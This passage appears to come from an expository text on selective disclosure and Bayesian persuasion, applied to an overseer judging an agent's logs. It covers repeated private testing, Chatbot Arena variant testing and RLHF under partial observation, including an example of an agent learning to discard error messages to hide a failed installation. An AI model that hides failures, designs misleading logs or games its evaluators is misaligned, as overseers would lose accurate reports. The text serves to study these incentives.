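The minimum principle helps the overseer in one way, because it leads the agent to prefer tests that fail less often and measure more accurately, which have a lower x̂. But the agent gains nothing from precision about good results. Suppose it replaces the gauge with a test that works equally often but shows only whether quality is above 41. The agent stays silent about the same jobs, so x̂ doesn't change. If the pass/fail test is slightly cheaper or more reliable, the agent will choose it. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that simple certificates are likely to dominate when sellers choose the tests.

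The agent also prefers an easy pass mark. The table compares pass marks for a test that works half the time. The last column gives the share of the variation in quality that the ratings capture, a standard measure of how informative they are.

| Pass mark | Rating for silence | Rating for a pass | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43 | 60 | 8% |
| 41 | 41 | 71 | 21% |
| 62 | 43 | 81 | 27% |
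| 80 | 46 | 90 | 21% |
| None (exact readings) | 41 | – | 31% |

The agent chooses a mark of 41 because that gives the lowest rating for silence, but the overseer would prefer 62. With the mark at 41, a job of quality 45 passes and gets a 71 like every other pass, even though the rating for silence is much closer to its quality. The overseer's best mark is halfway between the two ratings, so that each job gets the rating nearer to its quality. If a regulator banned marks below 62, the agent would choose 62, since any higher mark would raise the rating for silence.

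The agent chooses an easier mark when the test is more reliable. If the test works 99% of the time, the agent's preferred mark falls to 9. As the test approaches perfect reliability, the mark approaches zero and the overseer learns almost nothing from a pass.

DeMarzo and colleagues also consider agents who face different testing costs. In one example, assets are worth 0 or 100 with equal probability, and a test costs 20 points on average. About 47% of sellers take the test, and they receive an average price of 57 before paying for it. The rest receive 44, although their assets are just as good. A somewhat higher minimum pass mark would make prices more informative and reduce total spending on tests, because fewer sellers would take them. A monopoly certifier that charges for its tests sets a higher mark than the sellers would choose.

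### Repeating a test until it passes

An agent that tests in private may be able to run the same test many times. Suppose half of all machines are faulty, and a leak test passes 95% of sound machines and 5% of faulty ones. If the agent runs the test once and the machine passes, it has a 95% chance of being sound.

If the agent can run the test up to twenty times and show only a pass, a faulty machine gives it something to show with probability

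1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

A sound machine almost always passes, but a pass now means only a 61% chance that the machine is sound. With unlimited tries, a pass would be no evidence of soundness.

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal described the scientific version of this problem in 1979. *In the Literature* (2009) recounts his worst case, in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in researchers' file drawers.

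Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) show in *Strategic Private Experimentation* that hidden trials can persuade even an overseer who understands all this, provided each trial costs the agent something. Their agent wants approval whether or not the machine is sound. It runs tests one at a time, sees each result and can stop at any time. The overseer sees only the results the agent shows it.

Suppose each test is right 7/8 of the time and the overseer asks for one favorable result. After one failure, the agent thinks there is a 1/8 chance that the machine is sound, and the next test will succeed with probability 22%. If approval is worth four times the cost of a test, the expected gain from another try is 0.22 × 4 = 0.88 times that cost, so the agent gives up. The overseer knows this and can treat a favorable result as the outcome of a single test. A larger prize makes the agent more persistent,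 which makes a favorable result weaker evidence.

| Value of approval, in tests | What the agent does | Chance the machine is sound, given one favorable result |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Never tests | – |
| 4 | Tries once | 87.5% |
| 5 | Tries up to twice | 81% |
| 7.5 | Tries up to three times | 75% |
| 8 or more | Tries until it succeeds | 50% |

The overseer can respond by requiring more favorable results. If approval is worth ten tests, one favorable result is no evidence that the machine is sound, but two raise the chance that it is sound to 81%, because an agent that starts with two failures gives up. When approval is worth four tests, requiring two favorable results instead of one raises the overseer's confidence after an approval from 87.5% to 97%, but the agent wins approval slightly less often, including for sound machines.

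Asking for more favorable results does not always work. If tests are free, no number of favorable results can persuade the overseer, since the agent would keep testing until it had enough. Persuasion can also fail if the tests are too inaccurate, or if the overseer can read only a limited number of results and the agent has too much at stake. Felgenhauer and Schulte use the model to explain why a small environmental group may be more convincing than a large firm with the same evidence. They also suggest that cheaper computing has led journal editors to demand more robustness checks. Appendices made up about 6% of the average *Econometrica* paper in 1985 and 21% in 2009, though editors may have had other reasons to want longer appendices.

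### Antidepressant trials before and after registration

The antidepressant trials described in the first section cover two generations of drugs, so comparing them can show whether selective publication has declined. Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues examined 74 trials of 12 older drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared positive, but the FDA judged only 51% to be positive. The journals also exaggerated the drugs' effect by 32%.

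Requirements to register clinical trials took effect in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to report the results. In a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. Published results overstated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older ones.

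The improvement varied between drugs. Journals published all four negative trials of vortioxetine, but none of the five negative trials of vilazodone. With so few drugs, one company's habits can change the overall figures a lot. Comparing two periods also cannot show that the new rules caused the difference.

### Private tries before a public ranking

AI companies have been able to repeat tests in private too. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, visitors type a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model there and publish only the score of the one they chose to release. In early 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. The model it made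 public took second place, according to the paper's conference version. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking.

Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when the models are identical, because each score depends partly on luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

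Arena, the company that runs the ranking, replied that the identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error. That is true, since each score had a margin of about 20 points, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this error. If the margins are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

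The two sides disagree about how much private testing helps. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper reports a gain of about 100 points for only 10 variants. Arena objected that these gains depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

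New votes remove the effect of luck but not a real difference between variants. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good, but that depends on whether the model that wins the most votes is also the most useful. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its ranked Llama 4 model was customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly released version to the ranking as well.

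Arena also denied giving large companies special treatment, saying that any company could test as many variants as the site had capacity for. Singh and colleagues had proposed limiting the number of variants a company could test at once, for example to three, and permanently publishing every score. Arena, then called LMArena, adopted neither proposal in the policy it published in May 2025. It kept private results private, but promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

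### A duty to report everything

If a company had to publish every score, readers could see how many times it had tried. The case for such a rule is strong when the body of evidence is fixed. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik make that case for US colleges in *The Test-Optional Puzzle*. Many US colleges let applicants decide whether to submit standardized test scores, and they often argue that this helps them admit a more diverse class.

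Dessein and colleagues prove that a college which can commit to an admissions rule never does worse by requiring scores than by making them optional. A college that requires scores can copy any test-optional rule by asking each applicant, "Would you have submitted this score if you'd had the choice?" If the answer is no, it ignores the score and treats the applicant as the test-optional college would have. Applicants then have the same reasons to study, apply and answer as under the test-optional rule, so the outcome is the same. The college can also use the extra scores if that would improve the outcome.

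Similarly, an overseer who receives the maintenance agent's whole log could promise to ignore any entry the agent says it would have withheld. The proof holds even if the agent can secretly work to improve its results and if that work is harder for some agents than for others.

Colleges that cannot commit to a rule are unlikely to benefit from making scores optional either, because unraveling would lead all applicants to submit them. Yet 43% of applicants using the Common Application, a form that many US colleges accept, submitted no scores in 2022–23. Dessein and colleagues suggest that applicants may believe the colleges' promises not to penalize them for withholding scores.

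The proof assumes that the score exists under either policy. If taking the test is costly, requiring it may deter people from applying. More generally, a duty to report can change which evidence the agent gathers.

### When the agent would rather not find out

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) concluded in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that a seller will test its product and disclose the result if disclosure is voluntary, but might not if disclosure is mandatory. They called this conclusion paradoxical.

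Suppose the maintenance agent has a test that always works and shows the exact quality. If the agent must report every result, the overseer knows that a silent agent did not test, and rates it 50. Testing would also earn the agent a rating of 50 on average, so it skips the test if testing takes even a little effort.

Without a duty to report, the overseer cannot keep rating silence at 50. If it did, the agent could test in secret, show results above 50 and hide the rest, for an average rating of 62.5. The overseer therefore suspects that a silent agent has tested and is hiding something, and the rating for silence falls to 0. The agent has to test and show the result to avoid that rating. If testing takes 10 points off its score, the agent averages 40. With a duty to report, it could skip the test and keep its 50, but the overseer would learn nothing.

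Farrell (1985) and Shavell (1994) also found that agents can have more reason to pay for information when disclosure is voluntary. Whether the extra testing is worth its cost depends on what people do with the results. It may be a waste if they only adjust a rating that is already right on average, but well worth the money if the results lead someone to repair a dangerous machine.

### Openness when the two sides disagree about risk

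*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) describes an agent who avoids testing when required to report the results, even though testing is free. The agent and the overseer both want to keep a safe product and withdraw an unsafe one, but the agent is more willing to take a risk. The leading example is a drug company that could run further safety studies on a drug already on the market.

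Herresthal's agent can keep testing until a deadline, but a single test shows the mechanism. Of 100 machines, 80 are sound and 20 are faulty. The test proves 64 of the sound machines sound and 8 of the faulty ones faulty. The results for the other 16 sound machines and 12 faulty ones are inconclusive. An inconclusive result therefore lowers the chance that a machine is sound from 80% to 57%.

The overseer considers running a faulty machine twice as bad as shutting down a sound one. It runs untested machines but shuts down any machine with an inconclusive result. A cautious agent considers the two errors equally bad, while a bold one considers running a faulty machine half as bad as shutting down a sound one. Both would run a machine after an inconclusive result. The table counts shutting down a sound machine as a loss of 1.

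| | Sound machines shut down | Faulty machines running | Overseer's loss | Cautious agent's loss | Bold agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Test, with every result reported | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Test, with results hidden at will | 0 | 12 | 24 | 12 | 6 |

In the last row, the agent reports only the 8 machines it has proved faulty. The overseer keeps the other 92 running, since 87% of them are sound.

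A duty to report helps the overseer if the agent is cautious. The agent still tests, because it would lose 20 by not testing and 16 by testing openly, and the overseer's loss falls from 24 to 16. But a bold agent with the same duty won't test, because testing would raise its loss from 10 to 16. The overseer then loses 40 instead of 24 and the agent loses 10 instead of 6, so the duty leaves both worse off. It also leaves 8 machines running that the agent would otherwise have helped to shut down.

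Hidden testing has a second equilibrium, in which the overseer treats silence as a bad sign. In this equilibrium, the agent and the overseer each do as well as they would under mandatory reporting. Secrecy also has no advantage if the agent doesn't care about safety, because such an agent has no reason to look for faults that would lead to a shutdown.

In Herresthal's main model, a duty to report discourages testing only if the overseer would keep the product without further evidence. If the overseer would otherwise withdraw the product, the agent has nothing to lose by testing. This suggests that registries are less likely to discourage trials that a company needs for approval, such as the antidepressant trials, than voluntary studies of drugs already on sale. Turner and colleagues' figures cover only trials needed for approval, so they cannot show whether registration has discouraged voluntary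 ones.

Herresthal's result is consistent with the one about admission tests, because Herresthal's overseer cannot make a binding promise. If the overseer saw every result but could promise to shut down only machines proved faulty, the bold agent would test, and both sides would do as well as with hidden results. But the promise would be hard to keep after an inconclusive result, when the overseer would prefer to shut the machine down.

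Random inspection can do better than full openness or full secrecy. If the overseer sees the bold agent's results with probability 40% and otherwise relies on what the agent reports, the agent expects to lose 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 6 = 10 by testing. It would lose the same by not testing, so it is just willing to test, and the overseer's loss falls to 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 24 = 20.8. Herresthal shows that the best inspection rate is the highest one at which the agent still tests, so the rate must be lower when the conflict is larger.

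Penalties for withholding results can also reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) considers a seller who must pay damages if buyers discover that the seller hid an estimate of an asset's value. Higher damages, or a greater chance of discovery, make the seller disclose less often.

Making sellers pay damages for hiding estimates can lead them to hide more. Suppose an asset is worth anything from 0 to 100 and half of all sellers have an exact estimate. Without damages, sellers hide estimates below 41. If buyers expect to recover half of any overpayment caused by a hidden estimate, they will pay more for an asset whose seller is silent. A seller with an estimate just above 41 now prefers to hide it, because the price is higher and the small overpayment would lead to only small damages. As a result, sellers hide every estimate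 below 45.

### When the overseer can watch the testing

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Disclosure of Endogenous Information*, found that requiring an agent to report its results does not change the possible outcomes if the overseer sees which test the agent chose and the agent can choose any test, however crude. The overseer learns the result only if the agent reports it. The agent can run a cruder test that never produces the results it would have hidden from a detailed one, and then report everything.

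The bold agent, for instance, could use a warning light that comes on only when there is proof of a fault. The light would come on for 8 of the 100 machines. The overseer would shut those down and keep the rest running, so even under a duty to report everything, both sides would do as well as they do with hidden results. In Herresthal's model the agent has no such light. A test that could prove a fault could also be inconclusive, and under a duty to report, the bold agent can avoid revealing an inconclusive result only by not testing.

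## Bayesian persuasion: fixing the logging rules in advance

A warning light that comes on only when there is proof of a fault follows a logging rule. An agent that installs one decides before the test what the overseer can learn. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked in *Bayesian Persuasion* how much an agent could gain by choosing any such rule. In their model, the rule turns each outcome into a log entry, and it can do so at random. The overseer sees the rule and the entry, then makes a decision. Nobody can alter or hide the entry, and the overseer knows that the agent designed the rule for its own benefit.

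"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and chooses which forensic tests to order and what to ask the witnesses. The maintenance agent can similarly choose what its log will record. Suppose a job is sound with probability 0.3 and the overseer approves any job that is at least 50% likely to be sound, which is the right policy if approving an unsound job is as bad as rejecting a sound one. The agent wants approval whether or not the job is sound.

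Without a log, the overseer rejects every job. With a fully accurate log, it approves 30 in 100. The agent's best rule marks every sound job and three-sevenths of the unsound ones "clean", and marks the rest "faulty". Out of 100 jobs, 30 sound ones and 30 unsound ones then get a clean entry. A job with a clean entry has a 50% chance of being sound, which is just enough for the overseer to approve it. The overseer therefore approves 60 jobs, even though it knows that 70 of the 100 are unsound. A gauge that misses three faults in seven would have the same effect.

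### Why 60% is the limit

No rule can make the overseer more confident every night. By the law of iterated expectations, its beliefs must average to the prior, the probability it started with. Under the agent's rule, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Since the overseer approves only at a belief of 0.5 or more, the approval rate times 0.5 cannot exceed 0.3, so the rate cannot exceed 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication with a rational overseer would win the agent approval more often.

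The agent can also start from a target set of beliefs for the overseer and work backwards to a logging rule, because every set of beliefs that averages to the prior has a rule that produces it. Suppose the target is a clean entry 60% of the time and a belief of 0.5 after each one. Unsound jobs with clean entries must then make up 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of all jobs, which is 0.3/0.7 = 3/7 of the unsound ones.

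Graphing the agent's payoff against the overseer's belief gives the solution for other rewards. In the example, the payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher. A rule with two entries picks two points on this graph, and the agent's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining them. The line between the points at beliefs 0 and 0.5 has a height of 0.6 at the prior of 0.3, and no other line is higher there.

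Repeating this for every prior traces out the smallest concave curve that never falls below the payoff. (A curve is concave if a straight line between two of its points never passes above it.) Here the curve rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. The agent gains from designing the log at any prior where the curve lies above the original payoff. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) traces the method to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who advised the US arms control agency in the 1960s. The agency worried that American negotiating tactics might reveal something about the country's arsenal.

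### Proportional rewards and thresholds

If the agent's reward is proportional to the overseer's belief, the payoff is a straight line and coincides with the concave curve, so no logging rule helps the agent on average. The table gives the average reward under three logging rules for different ways of rewarding the overseer's belief p that the job is sound.

| Reward | Nothing logged | 3/7 of unsound jobs marked clean | Fully accurate log |
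|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: 100p | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Threshold: 100 if p is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Rising faster and faster: 100p² | 9 | 15 | 30 |
| Rising more and more slowly: 100√p | 55 | 42 | 30 |

A vague log helps the agent because the overseer approves a job once its belief that the job is sound reaches 0.5, and any confidence beyond that doesn't benefit the agent. A fully accurate log makes the overseer certain about 30 jobs. The agent's rule spreads the same total confidence over 60 jobs, leaving the overseer 50% confident in each, which is just enough for approval. If 60% of jobs were sound, the overseer would approve all of them without a log, so the agent would do best to log nothing.

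Earlier sections mostly used a proportional rating, and the agent could still gain by secretly switching to a riskier method or a different test. Here it can't, because the overseer sees the logging rule and adjusts its beliefs to match. A proportional reward therefore removes the incentive to design a vague log, but the agent can still choose its work based on the log entries that work will produce.

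The result for proportional rewards also requires the agent and the overseer to start with the same beliefs. Alonso and Câmara drop this assumption in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. Suppose quality is 0, 50 or 100. The overseer considers the three equally likely and expects 50, while the agent puts their chances at 50%, 10% and 40% and expects only 45. The agent can expect to gain by revealing some information, even though the overseer is already more optimistic than it is. If the log shows only whether a job scored 100, the overseer rates those jobs 100 and the rest 25. By the agent's estimates, the average rating is then 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 25 = 55, compared with 50 if the log shows nothing. The agent expects this gain because it considers a perfect job more likely than the overseer does.

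### What the overseer loses

Withholding does much less for the agent than designing the log. The table compares them, per 100 jobs.

| | Jobs approved | Sound jobs rejected | Unsound jobs approved | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Every job logged accurately and reported | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every job logged accurately, agent may withhold | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of jobs logged accurately, agent may withhold | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
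| Agent designs the log, every entry reported | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

When every job leaves an accurate log entry, the agent gains nothing by hiding a bad one, because the overseer rejects any job without a reported entry. When only half of the jobs leave an entry, 15 sound jobs and 70 unsound ones go unreported. The overseer rejects them all, so the gaps in the log deprive the agent of 15 approvals it deserved.

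The log that the agent designed doesn't help the overseer, which makes as many errors as it would with no log at all. This is because a faulty entry leads the overseer to reject a job it would have rejected anyway, and a clean entry leaves it indifferent between approving and rejecting. The log doesn't help a stricter overseer either. If approving an unsound job is three times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the overseer needs to be 75% confident that a job is sound before approving it. The agent then marks only 10 unsound jobs clean and gets 40 approvals. Those 10 errors are as bad for the overseer as rejecting all 30 sound jobs would have been.

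In this example, the overseer does better with an accurate log from which the agent can withhold entries than with full access to a log the agent designed.

### Who can commit to a rule

The agent's advantage depends on keeping to the rule after a bad night. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that such commitment is realistic in several settings. US prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose material evidence that favors the accused, and they would volunteer evidence against the accused anyway. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial's design before enrolling patients. A school can adopt a coarse grading policy, so that employers cannot tell its good students from its excellent ones. Kamenica explains that this works even if the school already knows each student's ability when it chooses the policy, as long as employers know how it assigns grades and there are enough students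 for the overall spread of ability to be predictable.

The closest equivalent for the maintenance agent is a set of logging options that it chooses before starting work, such as how large a fault must be to trigger an entry. These options commit the agent if the overseer can see them and the agent cannot change them overnight.

A published reporting policy is weaker because it is only a promise. When an unsound job gets a clean entry, the overseer cannot tell from that entry whether the agent followed the policy or broke it. Over many jobs, the overseer can at least check whether about 60% of entries are clean. An agent that expects to deal with the same overseers for years may also keep to its policy to protect its reputation.

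A trained policy can act as a commitment too. Once developers stop training an AI system, it turns outcomes into reports in the same way until someone changes it. An overseer can study that behavior on jobs of known quality, provided the system behaves the same way at work as during testing. But the fixed behavior may include editing bad entries, and an overseer who knew this would give clean entries little weight.

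An agent that can freely edit the log afterward can't commit to a logging rule. It would change every faulty entry to a clean one, so a job logged as clean would have only a 30% chance of being sound. The overseer would then approve nothing, and the agent would lose all 60 approvals.

Occasional editing does less damage. Suppose the overseer knows that the agent can rewrite the entry on one night in five, regardless of how the job went. The agent can compensate with a stricter rule that marks only two-sevenths of unsound jobs clean. Its edits bring the share back up to three-sevenths, and it still gets 60 approvals. But if it can edit on more than three nights in seven, a job with a clean entry is less than 50% likely to be sound even when the original log is fully accurate, so the overseer approves nothing.

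Demanding stronger evidence can backfire when the agent can fake a result. Felgenhauer and Xu (2021), in *The face value of arguments with and without manipulation*, study an overseer who approves any favorable result from a test of the required accuracy. Suppose approval is worth 100 points to the agent, which can either run one test for 10 points or fake a favorable result for 70. If the test has to be right 70% of the time, the agent passes on 42% of nights and nets 32 points on average. Faking would net only 30, so the agent runs the test. A favorable result then means a 50% chance that the job is sound. If the test has to be right 90% of the time, a favorable result from a real test would raise that chance to 79%. But the agent would pass only 34% of the time and net 24 points, so it fakes the result instead, which gives the overseer no information about the job.

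### When nobody reads the settings

The overseer also has to know the rule, and reading a page of logging settings takes time. Felgenhauer (2017), in *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, shows that persuasion can become impossible even when checking the rule takes only a little effort.

Suppose the overseer receives a clean entry and can check the settings behind it. At best, it will find the rule described above, under which the job has a 50% chance of being sound and approving it is no better than rejecting it. At worst, it will find that the agent set the log to mark everything clean. Rejecting the job without checking is as good in either case and saves the effort. If the overseer instead approved every clean entry without checking, the agent would mark everything clean. Persuasion therefore breaks down, and the agent loses its approvals because it is free to design a log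 that is barely good enough.

Limiting the agent's choice of logging rules can restore communication. If the agent must choose between a perfectly accurate log and a useless one, an overseer who checks the settings can learn for certain that a job is sound, which may make checking worth the effort. In the resulting equilibrium, the agent sometimes uses the accurate log and the overseer sometimes checks the settings.

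### When the agent can run more tests in secret

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the agent runs its test in the open. *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017) lets the agent design tests, run as many as it likes in secret, and show only the results it chooses. Each test costs something, and when the agent shows a result, the overseer also sees the test's design. The agent wins approval less often than with open testing, and the overseer gets better information. This holds in every equilibrium that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other.

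Felgenhauer describes the equilibrium that is best for the agent. The agent runs a single test that every sound job passes and that an unsound job passes with a probability equal to the cost of the test divided by the value of approval. If approval is worth ten times the cost of a test, that probability is 10%. An agent whose job fails knows the job is unsound, so repeating the test would give it a 10% chance of approval. The expected gain only equals the cost of the test, so the agent has no reason to repeat it. The overseer distrusts a pass on an easier test because the agent might have repeated that test until the job passed.

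| | Unsound jobs that pass | Approval rate | Chance that an approved job is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open test | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| Secret tests, approval worth 5 tests | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| Secret tests, approval worth 10 tests | 10% | 37% | 81% |
| Secret tests, approval worth 20 tests | 5% | 34% | 90% |

Higher stakes improve the overseer's information here because the agent can design its tests, and it responds to them by choosing a test too strict to be worth repeating. It would still prefer to test in the open, where it could use the easier test and win 60% of the time. When the accuracy of the tests was fixed, as in the previous section, higher stakes instead made the agent more persistent and each favorable result less convincing.

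An agent may also test in the open first and then run further tests in secret. This makes no difference in the original example. The agent already has its approval after a clean entry, and a faulty entry means the job is certainly unsound, so no further test can help.

A second reward level changes this. In an example adapted from *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023), 20% of jobs are sound. The overseer approves a job if it believes the job is at least 40% likely to be sound, and commends it at 80%. Approval is worth 1 to the agent, and commendation is worth 1.2. The agent's best open rule gives a clean entry to all 20 sound jobs in every 100 and to 30 of the unsound ones, for an average payoff of 0.5. But after a clean entry, the agent could secretly run a perfect test and show the result only if the job is sound. The overseer would then infer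 that any job with a clean entry and no further proof was unsound, and would stop approving such jobs. To be believed, the agent has to choose a rule that gives clean entries to the 20 sound jobs and only 5 unsound ones. The overseer then commends all 25, but the average payoff falls to 0.3.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) finds that the agent loses in this way only if the overseer is unsure how many secret tests it can run. If the overseer knows the limit is three, the agent can run three worthless tests and show all the results, which proves that it is hiding nothing.

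An agent with enough freedom to design its tests may not need to commit to anything. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study an agent that does all its testing in secret but cannot forge results. Suppose the agent in the original example can run either one test or two, with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. It chooses a test that every sound job and 32% of unsound jobs pass, runs it as many times as it can, and shows a pass if it gets one. On average over the two cases, three-sevenths of unsound jobs get a pass, so the agent again wins approval 60% of the time. Tests cost nothing in this model, unlike in Felgenhauer and Loerke's. The equilibrium depends on the overseer rejecting results from any unexpected test, which it can justify by suspecting that the agent is hiding something worse.

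### Persuasion over many steps

*Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* (2023) points out that an agent with a limited choice of tests may do better with several tests in a row than with one. Suppose the only test available is right 65% of the time. One pass raises the overseer's belief from 30% to 44%, which is too low for approval, and two passes raise it to 60%. A single open test therefore never wins approval, but two open tests win it 21% of the time. If the agent can keep testing in the open until it has two more passes than failures, it wins about half the time. The overseer sees every failure and is still right to approve once the agent reaches that lead.

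Reports can also influence a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues' *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (2021) models this as a Markov decision process, in which the chance of moving to each new state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The agent sees something relevant at every step and commits in advance to a rule for reporting it, while the overseer chooses the actions. If the overseer considers only its immediate reward, a computer can find the agent's best reporting rule efficiently. If the overseer plans ahead, even getting close to the best rule is intractable in general, unless P = NP.

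An overseer that plans ahead makes the agent's problem harder because it may act to get more information. In one small example, the agent wants the overseer to reach a particular final state. Full information draws a short-sighted overseer to the next stage, and from there it moves to the final state, so the agent earns 6. With the same information, a far-sighted overseer keeps returning to the stage where the reports are useful, and the agent earns only 4/3. Vaguer reports would give the overseer less reason to return. The agent does better still by reporting truthfully and threatening to stop reporting permanently if the overseer ignores its advice. The threat works only if the agent can commit to staying silent even when it would later prefer to resume reporting.

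## Agents trained on what an evaluator can see

In the models so far, the agent predicts how the overseer will respond and acts accordingly. A trained AI system can learn to behave the same way without making such predictions, because training reinforces whatever behavior received high ratings.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models such as ChatGPT. People pick the output they prefer from each pair. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The evaluator who picks between outputs is the overseer, and the reward model's score is the rating. Real quality affects the score only through what the evaluator sees, so the weight on the true outcome, α, is 0.

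An evaluator judging an agent that has spent an hour running commands may see only a log, whereas one reading a short answer sees all of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what RLHF teaches an agent when the evaluator sees only part of what it did.

### How good the log looks

Let G be the total value of what happened during a job. In the standard model of RLHF, an evaluator who sees everything prefers job 1 to job 2 with probability

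1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

where β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better job. If β is 0.1, the evaluator prefers a job that is 10 points better 73% of the time. The formula also works in reverse. From how often evaluators prefer one job to another, the training system can calculate the difference in value between them, and with enough comparisons it learns all it needs to find the best behavior.

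An evaluator who sees only a job's log has to guess what happened. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced the log, and then compares the two jobs by their expected values. They call this expected value G_obs, which corresponds to the rating b. A training system built on the false assumption that the evaluator saw everything treats G_obs as G. It therefore looks for the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest J_obs, the average of G_obs over the jobs the policy produces, when it should look for the one with the highest J, the average of G.

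A log can make a job look better than it was, which Lang and colleagues call overestimation error, or worse than it was, which they call underestimation error. They use the averages of these errors to define two ways in which a policy can be worse than the truly best one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy and a higher J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy but a lower J.

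Deceptive inflation does not require an intention to deceive. Overjustification is less familiar, because giving the overseer a more accurate picture is usually good. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail. The advisor is better informed than after a 15-minute summary, but the two have no time left to plan next steps.

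Their Theorem 4.5 applies when what happened fully determines the log. If the policy that RLHF favors is not truly the best, and the best policy does not also maximize J_obs, then the favored policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any single job, overestimation minus underestimation equals G_obs − G, so on average

overestimation error − underestimation error = J_obs − J.

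Compared with the best policy, the favored one has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so J_obs − J is larger. This difference can be larger only if overestimation has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation has fallen, which is overjustification. The result also covers direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The result identifies the kind of failure to expect but not its size.

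### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that first installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics processors. The total becomes 11 if that installation succeeds and −4 if it fails. The agent can also run the installation with an option that discards error messages. The log still shows a success, but after a failure it shows only the entry for the driver, as if the agent had stopped there. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so hiding one lowers the total by another r points, to −4 − r.

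When the log shows only the driver, the evaluator believes with probability h that the agent hid a failure and with probability 1 − h that it stopped. The rating for this log is therefore

h × (−4 − r) + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − h(5 + r).

Discarding errors changes the log only when the installation fails. A logged failure earns a −4, so RLHF favors hiding errors if 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

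h < 5 / (5 + r).

If r is 1, the threshold is 83%, so an evaluator who is 80% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure still trains the agent to hide failures. The table gives the average true value and average rating of each policy for two cases with r = 1.

| | Success 50% likely, h = 0.5: true value | Rating | Success 10% likely, h = 0.9: true value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
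| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When success is 50% likely, the agent learns to hide errors, and the evaluator overrates its work by 1.5 points on average. A more suspicious evaluator would fix this. But when success is only 10% likely, the agent should stop after installing the driver, and a suspicious evaluator mistakes the resulting log for evidence of a hidden failure. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, with full logging, to show that it has nothing to hide. This behavior, called overjustification, loses 3.5 points.

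A less suspicious evaluator would not get the agent to stop either. Stopping always produces the driver-only log. An agent that hides errors produces that log only when the installation fails and gets an 11 when it succeeds, so hiding errors always earns a better average rating than stopping. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is the best policy, but RLHF never selects it, whatever the evaluator believes.

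### Logging a success in needless detail

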